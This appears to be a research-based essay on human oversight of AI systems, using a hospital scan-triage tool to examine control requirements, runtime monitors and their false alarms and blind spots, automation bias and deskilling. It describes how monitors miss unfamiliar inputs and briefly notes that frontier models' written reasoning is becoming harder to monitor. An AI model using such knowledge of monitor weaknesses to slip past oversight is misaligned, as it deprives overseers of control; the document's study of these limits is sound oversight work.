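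People control the scan tool indirectly when they choose its threshold or decide to use it only on adults. Firlej and Taeihagh note that people can trust a design because of its observed reliability, without knowing how it works. This is enough only until conditions change, and the change may go unnoticed.

Gaube and colleagues separate the work by layers, which is probably the most useful scheme for a hospital because it shows who should be looking at what. Applied to the scan reader, it looks like this:

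| Layer of oversight | Who watches | What they look at | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist | One patient's scan and the tool's output | Override the output for that patient |
| Systemic | Developers and a clinical safety officer | Results across many patients | Retrain the tool, or change how staff use it |
| Compliance | A compliance officer | Patient reports, regulations and contracts | Require the hospital or the developer to put a breach right |

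People in every layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass problems on to another layer. A radiologist who finds her third odd miss in a week can correct the diagnoses herself, but she needs the systemic layer to find out why the misses happened. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is unavailable, unnoticed or misread. Intervention fails if the person lacks the authority or skill to act, or if no workable action exists at the time. Adding people doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues tried their scheme on a hiring system, they found that its two official overseers risked a diffusion of responsibility, in which each leaves the work to the other.

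### What survives when nobody can foresee the behaviour

Causal power depends least on foresight, because a person can stop a system without knowing why it is failing. But the person needs a wide enough range of responses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains this with Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must be able to counteract whatever the environment produces. A heating system must be powerful enough for a blizzard, but even a powerful heater is useless if its thermostat measures the temperature only once a year. If the radiologist can only correct diagnoses, she has no response to a badly ordered list of scans. A button that switches off the tool's ordering and lists the scans by arrival time would work against any ordering error, including ones nobody has foreseen. The designers have to build that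 button, and the hospital has to make sure that someone can read the scans in time without the tool.

Epistemic access is weakened most. Manheim and Homewood cite a basic result of control theory, that control requires a known system and sufficient feedback. A neural network in new conditions is not known in that sense, and the radiologist cannot predict which bleeds it will miss. Often she doesn't need to, because she can read the scan herself, and her skill doesn't depend on how the network works. People lose this advantage when they cannot judge the output independently. Manheim and Homewood's example is a language model that changes the code of a large program. Even the program's developers often do not understand the effects of a change, so watching the changes as they happen achieves little. More reviewers will not necessarily help either, because a second reader may catch what a tired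 colleague overlooked, but not a type of failure that neither knows how to recognise.

Some knowledge has to move to the systemic layer because no single person sees enough cases. Suppose the tool caught 87% of bleeds when the hospital bought it and now catches 75%. For a radiologist who sees five bleeds a month, the tool's average misses would rise from 0.65 a month to 1.25, which she could easily put down to chance. Forty such radiologists would together see 200 bleeds a month, and the tool's misses would rise from about 26 to about 50. Someone who pools their results would notice within a month, provided the radiologists had found and recorded the misses.

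Tracking is harder to secure, because designers who take on the duty still cannot foresee every circumstance. They know the training data better than the radiologist does, but they don't know what scanner the next hospital will buy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes to an input may produce chaotic changes in the output. Designers and institutions can, however, narrow the range of circumstances in which a system is used. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists could remain under control if road planners gave it separate lanes. Similarly, a hospital can choose not to use the tool with scanners on which nobody has tested it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would extend the operational design domain to cover where people ought to use a system as well as where it can work.

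These limits have to cover the people as well as the machine. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that relies on someone inside to take over when rain makes it unsafe. If a company uses the car to transport children, this oversight no longer works because the children can't take over.

Self-control and fitting intentions don't require foresight, but good generalisation can undermine them. The better a system handles new cases, the rarer its failures become, and the more sensible it seems to attend to something else. The radiologist can't solve that by trying harder, because the hospital sets her shifts, her targets and the number of scans she reads. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may not be feasible at all in systems of several interacting AI models, which would leave people with indirect control.

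### Whether anyone has to understand the system

Tracing requires someone to understand the system's capabilities, which seems impossible if nobody can foresee what the system will do. One objection is that requiring full understanding would rule out much that people already rely on. Chin and colleagues mention a truck driver who neither designed nor built his brakes. He can still check them, use them and report a fault. His employer gets parcels delivered on time largely through rules and bonuses, without directing his every move. The radiologist trusts a colleague's report without knowing how the colleague's brain recognises a bleed.

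Neither account requires full understanding. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers may be unsure or ignorant about parts of their situation as long as they know enough to achieve their aims. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a pilot who has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. The pilot must still check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft's systems will allow the right action in an emergency, and designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

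Relying on something without understanding its inner workings is easier to justify for brakes and colleagues than for an AI system that reads scans. Engineers can usually explain how brakes wear out, and a colleague can say that she has never seen a case like this one. A learned system gives no such warning unless its designers have built one in. A reasonable standard is therefore that someone understands the limits of the evidence for the system. A hospital doesn't need to be able to interpret the system's weights to know that nobody has tested it on children.

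Accepting responsibility is not enough for control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome. Similarly, a hospital that knowingly uses the tool on an untested scanner is responsible for the bleeds the tool misses. But the person doesn't control how the coin lands, and the hospital's willingness to take the blame doesn't help the patient waiting in the queue.

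### Requirements for control

A hospital, an army or a carmaker that wants to control a system that generalises therefore needs:

- evidence of how the system behaves in stated conditions, and someone who keeps it within them;
- a way to notice when the system meets a situation that this evidence does not cover;
- people who can recognise a wrong output, or a missing one, without relying on the system, and who have the time and the incentive to look;
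- an intervention that works before harm occurs, leads to a safe state, and does not depend on knowing why the system failed;
- at least one named person who understands the system's limits, accepts responsibility for its effects and has the authority to restrict or withdraw it;
- proof that the whole arrangement reduces harm, renewed whenever the system, its users or its surroundings change.

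## Detecting that a system faces an unfamiliar situation

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system in use and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback. For the head-scan tool, it might mark any scan on which the tool's result is doubtful, which could give the radiologist on the night shift a reason to open the scan at the bottom of the queue. Most monitors compute a number $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and raise an alarm when that number crosses a threshold, but they differ in what the number measures.

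### Confidence and the cost of asking

A network that sorts scans into categories computes a raw score $z_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the network's confidence. When it falls below a threshold, the tool can abstain, which means giving no answer, and hand the case to a person. Engineers call this handover deferral.

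Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, sets the threshold by comparing costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a referral costs $c$. If the most likely answer has probability $p$, answering costs $1-p$ on average, so the system should refer the case when

$$1 - p > c$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates that if referring a case to a person does 0.2 times as much harm as a wrong answer ($c = 0.2$), a system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Some errors do more harm than others. If a missed bleed does as much harm as interrupting a radiologist 100 times, a triage tool should leave a scan in the queue only when the chance of a bleed is below 1%. The harm of a referral can also vary from case to case, since interrupting the only radiologist on a night shift is more disruptive than interrupting one of six during the day.

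The rule is optimal only if $p$ is the true probability, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible to know exactly in practice. A network's probabilities are estimates learned from its training scans. They also add up to 1 across the answers the network can give, so none is left for "neither of these". If someone ran a knee scan through the head-scan tool, the network would still divide all the probability between "bleed" and "no bleed".

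### Distance from the training data

A monitor can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing pixels would achieve little, because two healthy heads differ in thousands of them. The monitor therefore compares features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, describe a widely used version, the Mahalanobis distance:

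$$d(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

$\phi(x)$ is the list of features for scan $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average list for training scans with answer $c$, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the features vary, separately and together. Because of $\Sigma^{-1}$, a difference counts for less in directions where the training scans varied more. If those scans ranged from dark to bright but were all equally sharp, a slightly grainy scan could lie farther away than a very bright one.

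Developers typically set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. They can do this without any examples of unfamiliar inputs, but one ordinary scan in 20 then raises a false alarm.

### Disagreement between two systems

Many rules can fit the same training examples, so two networks trained separately may give different answers in cases the examples don't settle. An early driving experiment used such disagreement to call in a person. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) paired the first version of Tesla's Autopilot, whose workings they could not inspect, with their own steering network, trained on data from 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 cars. Their monitor added up the differences between the two systems' proposed steering angles over one second. If the total exceeded a threshold, a screen in the car alerted the driver. A live version ran in a Tesla during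 the evening rush hour with a delay of less than 0.2 seconds.

Fridman and colleagues tested the monitor on 6,500 occasions when the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. The monitor distinguished the seconds around these moments from ordinary driving with 90.4% accuracy. However, the researchers sampled both kinds of driving equally, and ordinary driving is far more common on the road. At the six seconds they counted per occasion, these moments make up about 2.6% of the 420 hours. If the monitor misclassifies 9.6% of each kind, only about one warning in five would be correct. The researchers also treated every occasion as a situation that a person handled better, although drivers sometimes take over just to leave the motorway.

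The same researchers tried the idea on photographs, where the right answers are known. Two standard image-recognition networks gave different first answers on 23.3% of the pictures. Sending those pictures to a person would cut the main network's error rate from 25.2% to 10.7%, assuming the person is always right. Sending the same number of randomly chosen pictures would cut it only to 19.3%. Both networks gave the same wrong answer on the remaining 10.7%. They had learned from the same collection of photographs, so some shared mistakes were likely. A hospital that buys a second scan reader to check the first should therefore ask whether the two learned from the same scans.

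### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee about how often the system will be wrong. Conformal prediction offers one by returning a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. For example, a tool for skin lesions might return "mole or melanoma" when it cannot separate the two. To get sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time, a developer can proceed as follows:

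1. Collect 99 cases with known answers that the network did not train on. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, calculate how far off the network was, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose result would be within the limit.

If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The general guarantee is

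$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(x)$ is the set, $y$ the right answer and $\alpha$ the tolerated error rate, here 10%. It holds for any network, however badly trained, although a bad network needs larger sets to achieve it.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new case with any calibration case would not change any probabilities. Scans from the hospital's new scanner are not exchangeable with calibration scans from the old one. *CLEAR* (2025) warns that some conformal methods fail catastrophically after even slight departures from this assumption.

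Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested the guarantee that conformal prediction offers on tissue images from five clinics. They trained networks to detect tumours in images from three of the clinics. The guarantee held on new images from those clinics but failed at the other two. It also failed when the researchers changed only the proportion of images with tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, so a hospital can fix the problem if it has someone to label that many images.

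The guarantee also holds only on average. Mehrtens and colleagues found that, on images of skin lesions, the sets contained the right answer more often than guaranteed for common moles and less often for melanoma. Such sets add little to a tool with only two possible answers. The head-scan tool could meet a 90% guarantee by returning "bleed or no bleed" for 90% of scans and a single wrong answer for the rest.

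It is hard to predict how much a distribution shift will weaken conformal prediction's guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight tasks from a supply-chain dataset, with models trained on records from before the COVID-19 pandemic and tested on records from after July 2020. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The share that did so fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which would fail badly. Models that relied heavily on one input variable tended to fail worst, and a developer could check for this reliance in advance. But the pattern was much weaker for neural networks than for the decision-tree models that Lee mainly studied.

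### Learned deferral

Handing a case to a person helps only if the person is likely to do better. In learned deferral, developers train a model to decide who should take each case, using past cases that both the machine and a person have judged. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule, which is to defer when

$$P(m = y \mid x) \geq \max_k P(y = k \mid x)$$

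Here $m$ is the person's answer, so the left side is the chance that the person is right. The right side is the chance that the best possible machine is right. This is Chow's rule with the penalty for referral set to the person's chance of error.

A radiologist's accuracy changes over the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of cancer-free mammograms in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. A deferral model that has learned how accurate a radiologist is when fresh will send her too many cases once she is tired. Mou and colleagues' model also considers whether the expert's recent answers were right, and it improved accuracy in tests with simulated experts. In a hospital, someone would have to check the radiologist's answers soon enough for the results to be useful to the model.

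*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral on real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. Standard learned deferral was 92.0% accurate, the same as the AI tool alone. Letting the model choose a third option, in which the radiologist sees the tool's output as well as the X-ray, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. This is a large gain, though from a small dataset. However, a version of the model that received only the disease name, and no image, did equally well. It had learned which reader was better at which disease, and could not have noticed an unusual X-ray.

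### Results on recent benchmarks

To compare detectors, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and look at how well the scores separate them. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses gets 50%. Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 methods across three kinds of images, and four of them show the pattern:

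| Method | Everyday photographs | Medical images | Industrial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 81.5% | 57.8% | 73.1% |
| Distance, using one layer of the network | 80.8% | 83.5% | 95.3% |
| Distance, using several layers, tuned on unfamiliar examples | 74.8% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| PRISM | 90.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |

PRISM, Krumpl and colleagues' own method, combines features from early and late layers of the network and needs no unfamiliar examples for tuning. It had the best average, 93.9%. The tuned method did better on medical images but fell to 54.4% on a large collection of everyday photographs, so a hospital cannot choose a detector by its results on such photographs.

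The averages make the detectors look more reliable than they would be in use. With the threshold set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, PRISM missed about 24% of unfamiliar inputs on average, and 21% of the medical ones. Unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data are even harder to detect. With its threshold set the same way, the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 61% of images from a set chosen to resemble its familiar photographs, compared with 18% of images of textures, which look nothing like them.

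Unfamiliar medical images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 methods on 14 medical datasets. On such images, the network's confidence scored about 53%, barely better than guessing. The tuned distance method came first here too, but largely because it was good at noticing changes in equipment. It separated the images almost perfectly when a new type of cell came with a different species, scanner and institution, but did much worse when only the type of cell was new. In a hospital, such a monitor might flag every image from a new scanner, which the staff already know about, and miss a disease the tool has never encountered.

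### Why most alarms are false

Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, which makes individual alarms much less informative than the benchmark scores suggest. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

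$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

A catch rate of 95% is generous. At PRISM's average of about 76%, 1.5% of alarms would be real. Even with a 95% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the threshold stricter, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar inputs. People who have to check more than 50 false alarms for each real one may also stop taking alarms seriously.

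The same monitor can be much more useful to someone who looks at many cases together. When a hospital installs a new scanner, most of the images it produces may be unfamiliar. If the monitor flags 5% of ordinary scans and 76% of unfamiliar ones, the alarm rate for that scanner will jump on the first day, and a safety officer can notice this without trusting any single alarm. This works for shifts that affect many inputs, but it doesn't help detect a single unfamiliar scan among a thousand.

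An officer who sees the jump still has to find out whether the tool is making more mistakes. Lee's shift tests could not show this for the supply-chain models. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten methods for predicting a model's accuracy after a shift, using 1,444 models and 29 datasets. The methods worked on some shifts, such as artificially corrupted images, but were not reliable across complex real-world shifts. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of the tool's answers on scans from the new scanner.

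### Confident errors and changed meanings

Confidence thresholds work only if the system is less confident in unfamiliar situations, but sometimes it is more confident. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to name surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. When it answered "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys. A monitor that referred low-confidence cases to a surgeon would have referred many familiar images and missed most of the unfamiliar ones.

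In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs. Training a network to separate a set of categories teaches it the features that distinguish them, and gives it no incentive to learn others. They trained one network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features it computed for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, so a distance score was barely better than guessing at identifying the dogs as unfamiliar. Similarly, a head-scan tool trained only to separate bleeds from healthy scans might treat a tumour without bleeding as a healthy scan. Across 14 image-recognition models, confidence-based scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

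Li and colleagues also tried the common remedies. Training several networks and measuring their joint uncertainty estimates doubt about which known answer is right, and that doubt shrinks as the training data grow, even for inputs that match none of the answers. Larger models helped slowly. Adding an "other" category helped when the new inputs resembled the examples in it. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other", put bottles and cans in the "other" category but could not place hamsters and mice correctly.

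They conclude that using such classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed. That seems slightly too strong given PRISM's results a year later, which came partly from using early layers that keep details the final layer discards. The criticism also matters less for deferral than for detection, because the radiologist should look at a scan the network is unsure about, whether the scan is unfamiliar or is a familiar kind with a very faint bleed. Confident errors remain a serious problem, since at PRISM's miss rate about one in four unfamiliar inputs still passes as normal.

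A monitor can also read the reasoning that a general-purpose model writes out as it works. However, the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence in the most capable ("frontier") models.

A monitor that examines only inputs cannot detect a concept shift, such as the one in which a pattern that had indicated hostile activity came to indicate a civilian supply operation. If the distribution of images is unchanged, so is the distribution of any score $s(x)$ calculated from them, and no threshold can separate the old situation from the new one. A second system trained on the same earlier conflicts would probably agree with the first. The conformal guarantee would also fail, because it assumes that the relation between images and answers stays the same, but the prediction sets would look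 normal.

Only new information about the right answers can reveal this kind of change. A hospital gets this information when later tests confirm or contradict a diagnosis, so it can compare the tool's accuracy from month to month.

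## How well people catch an AI system's mistakes

When a monitor gives no warning, or a hospital has no monitor, radiologists have to notice a tool's mistakes on their own. An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* tested how well doctors do this when an AI system keeps getting worse.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played 40 recorded heart sounds to 48 physicians, who classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told the physicians the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set the recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign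 of malfunction. Half of the physicians saw the recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The unaided answers of those who judged first stayed about as accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. In the first block, the physicians did worse than the system they were checking. In the other three, they did better than the system but worse than physicians working unaided. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

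Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

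Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience did not affect the results. A real malfunction would probably be more gradual and less consistent than this one. Doctors in a clinic also know more about a patient than the age group and sex shown on a screen, but they are busier and are not taking part in an experiment about AI.

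### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, against other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

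| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was correct | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in the mammogram study, but even the best group was wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed brain scans for aneurysms, with and without AI marks. When the AI marked a harmless structure, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Each group had only three readers, so the difference between this result and the mammogram study's may not mean much.

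Training people about AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment, and would be about twice as large on the three faulty cases if the errors affected only those cases. The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows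 the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice, but not whether a hospital should provide ChatGPT.

People also fail to act on an AI system's correct advice. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists assessed 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI system rated every severe case as highly probable. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases, and with the system's help they did only slightly better. They kept missing a less obvious form of the disease even when the system gave the correct diagnosis. Training doctors to be more sceptical of AI might therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

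### Whether a person and an AI system do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$).

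The result depended mainly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). One team ran the same experiment on different tasks and found both patterns. In recognising birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

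In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most oversight works. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger update, used AI agents to search the literature and extract the results of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to results in any particular hospital.

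These analyses measure performance over all cases, but oversight is meant mainly for unusual ones. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that examined unfamiliar inputs in three difficult tasks. People working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone on these inputs either.

### What checking every case achieves

A reviewer who catches about half of a system's mistakes may still achieve little, as a calculation with illustrative rates shows. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 cases through an AI tool. The tool is wrong in 2% of the 950 cases with familiar input and 20% of the 50 cases with unfamiliar input. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in familiar cases and 30% in unfamiliar ones, and they wrongly overturn 1% of the tool's correct outputs.

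| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Errors by the tool | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 11.4 | 3 | 14.4 |
| New errors that reviewers make | 9.3 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Errors that remain | 16.9 | 7.4 | 24.3 |

After people have checked all 1,000 cases, the number of errors has fallen only from 29 to about 24. The reviewers caught 14 errors but introduced almost 10, because there were 971 correct outputs for them to spoil. In general, if the tool's error rate is $e$, reviewers catch a share $c$ of its errors, and they overturn a share $w$ of its correct outputs, then checking reduces the total only if

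$$c\,e > w\,(1-e)$$

In this example, reviewers who overturned 1.5% of correct outputs would introduce as many errors as they corrected. If the manufacturer halved the tool's error rate and the reviewers still caught the same share of errors, overturning even the original 1% of correct outputs would do more harm than good. This may be part of why adding people tends to make results worse when the AI performs better than they do.

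In a breast screening experiment, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*) had four radiologists check first readings of mammograms from 220 women. An AI system had made about half of the first readings and other radiologists the rest. Across both kinds of reading, the checkers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and found the cancer in 20 of 52 readings where the first reader had missed it. They also wrongly changed 68 of 1,314 correct readings (5.2%), including 13 where they dismissed a cancer the first reader had found, so the net gain was seven detected cancers.

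Checking still helped in this experiment, reducing the number of wrong readings from 446 to 301, because a quarter of the first readings were wrong. If radiologists corrected and wrongly changed readings at the same rates in the 1,000 cases, the number of errors would rise from 29 to about 65. That estimate is probably too high, since the researchers had deliberately included many cancers, and radiologists who expect fewer mistakes would presumably change fewer readings. Fifty-five of the 68 wrongful changes would have sent a healthy woman for more tests rather than missed a cancer.

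### When mistakes are rare

The experiments with wrong advice used far higher error rates than a hospital would tolerate, such as 12 in 40 mammograms or three in six written cases. Reviewers who meet one error in several hundred cases may behave quite differently, but there is much less evidence about them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool read job applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose tool was deliberately imperfect. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed the automation's faulty prompts or overlooked problems it had missed. Error rates reached about 55% even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

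Checking an AI system's work is also unpleasant. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to review an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small and did not measure how many errors people caught, but a radiologist with a target for scans per hour also has limited time for each scan.

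The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to specify, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But taking over requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. The machine also tends to fail when something unusual is happening, so the operator needs more skill than before despite having had less practice. The first generation of supervisors can rely on what they learned by doing the job manually, but their successors never had that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training people.

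The best-known test of this idea in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on for some days and off for others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

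The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways not captured by the researchers' adjustments for age and sex. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before the clinics had the system. That would be odd if the only change was that doctors had become worse at working without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed.

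*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of skill at finding polyps. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the rate before AI.

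Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the system is gone, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish drop was real, reduced attention seems a more likely cause than lost skill, because three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to forget how to find a growth. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. Neither study tests Bainbridge's argument very well, because she was worried about people who have stopped doing the job, and these doctors still did the whole procedure themselves.

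### Which remedies work

The most popular proposal is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that they think about the case first. Half of the physicians in the heart-sound study did this, and it did not help them overall. In the last block, they got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their unaided answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so they must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Deciding first may still be worthwhile for maintaining skills, as Schlicker and colleagues note, but it takes more time.

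Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a mixed record. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but this comparison is between different experiments, which could have differed in other ways. In a 2023 JAMA study by Sarah Jabbour's team, a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The explanations therefore prevented only about two points of the loss.

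Explanations may work better when people also find out whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). When they got both, they tended to do better ($g = 0.30$), although the uncertainty range includes zero. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback, and none compared people with and without it in the same experiment. In radiology, feedback may also come weeks late.

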